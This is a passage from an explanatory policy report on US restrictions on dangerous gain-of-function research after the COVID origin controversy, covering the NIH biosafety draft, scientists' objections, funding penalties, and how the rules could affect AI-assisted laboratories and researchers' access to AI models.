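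*Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* blames the scientific establishment for part of the damage. Besides the Lancet statement, it cites a March 2020 letter in Nature Medicine whose authors did not consider any laboratory scenario plausible. They had earlier discussed their suspicions in a private call with other virologists and the heads of research funders. Scientists may change their minds for good reasons, but the public learned of the doubts only after seeing the confident conclusion.

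This argument is persuasive about institutions. EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute were penalized over missing or late records, and Morens's crime was concealment, so openness would have removed the official grounds for all three cases. It is less certain that openness would have protected the whole field. Politicians had strong reasons to look for someone to blame, and a frank admission in 2020 that a leak was possible might have led to the restrictions sooner.

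A draft NIH biosafety policy partly addresses the first lesson. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend rules that now cover genetic engineering to all biological hazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. Each institution would have to sign an assurance of compliance and keep a current list of its biosafety committee's members on its website, according to a comparison by the NIH (2026). It would also have to report any incident in the two highest-security types of laboratory, including possible exposures. The consultation closed in October.

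The second lesson is that broad restrictions driven by fear can hamper the research that protects the public. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said that the July policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports similar concerns among infectious disease and biosafety specialists.

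The worry is plausible because scientists deciding which strains a vaccine should cover, or which mutations in a bird virus should raise an alarm, need to know what the changes do. Experiments that test this can come close to meeting the policy's definition. The government replies that it still allows the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. But the definition does not automatically exempt that work, and reviewers are asked to weigh its benefits against the possible harm. Nobody has yet measured how much vaccine or surveillance research the policy has stopped, so the warnings are still predictions, and they come from people whose own work it restricts.

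Restricting American research may also do little to reduce the worldwide risk. A former senior health official from the Trump administration told Axios that the number of laboratories doing this kind of research has grown despite the political backlash.

Supporters of the second lesson sometimes argue it in ways that weaken their case. In the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), experts accuse journalists of false balance and of promoting an anti-science agenda. They are right that most of the published evidence favours an animal origin, but they also concede that the origin is not conclusively known. More than half of Americans suspect a laboratory origin, and the word "conspiracies" is likely to remind them of the Lancet statement.

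A laboratory can disclose its accidents promptly and still object to a vague ban. Its objection will probably be more persuasive if it has disclosed the accidents first.

### What laboratories that use AI could lose

If an AI-assisted experiment went wrong at an American university, the university and its scientists would probably get most of the official blame. The July policy places duties on researchers, on institutions that receive federal life-science funding and on the agencies that fund them. It places none on a company merely because its model suggested the experiment. The public might blame the company more, since people trust company scientists much less than university scientists, but officials tend to punish those under their authority. The Wuhan institute, the suspected source of the pandemic, lost only its American funding, while scientists in the United States who had never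 worked with it lost permission to do whole categories of research.

The policy is less strict about AI itself. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biology, and that a group of officials will monitor developments. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for federal money unless it involves a foreign person, institution or country that the government has listed as a concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make what the computer designed.

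The laboratory therefore has to judge a design before anyone has tested it, which is hard with the novel sequences that biological design tools produce. If the work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. Both the scientist and the institution could lose up to five years of federal life-science funding for failing to recognise and report it.

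That penalty is large compared with the mistake, because a university could lose money for cancer or diabetes research after one group misjudged one organism. However, five years is the maximum, and agencies might never impose the penalty on a whole institution. Universities must also accept that their compliance affects the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the main US law against defrauding the government, so a false certificate could lead to a lawsuit as well as a lost grant. The federal panel may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is harmless.

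Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) alerted its researchers to the ban within weeks. Any institution that proposes work that could fall under the ban will need a review committee of at least five experts and an official to certify its applications. A laboratory without federal funding has fewer duties, but ignoring the policy could count against it if it later applies for a grant.

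Scientists could also lose access to AI models. OpenAI bases its exclusion of dangerous gain-of-function research on the 2025 order, so the government's wording can affect what a scientist may ask a model as well as what a grant will pay for. Companies that vet institutions could withdraw access from a university after an accident, or from every laboratory in the same field. None has announced such a rule, and no US law requires one.

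Innocent scientists could lose access too. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens in Anthropic's five cases are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. He would want to see a researcher's publications, funding and institution before drawing conclusions. An AI company often sees only the conversation, and after a disaster it would have good reason to refuse doubtful requests before asking about them.

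The policy is especially likely to affect immunologists, because one of the seven outcomes it lists is disrupting a useful immune response or making a vaccine less effective. Scientists who study how viruses evade immunity, often to improve vaccines, could need federal clearance for experiments they once considered routine. An immunologist who says "we" would most naturally mean these colleagues, and they could lose funding even if the public still trusted them.
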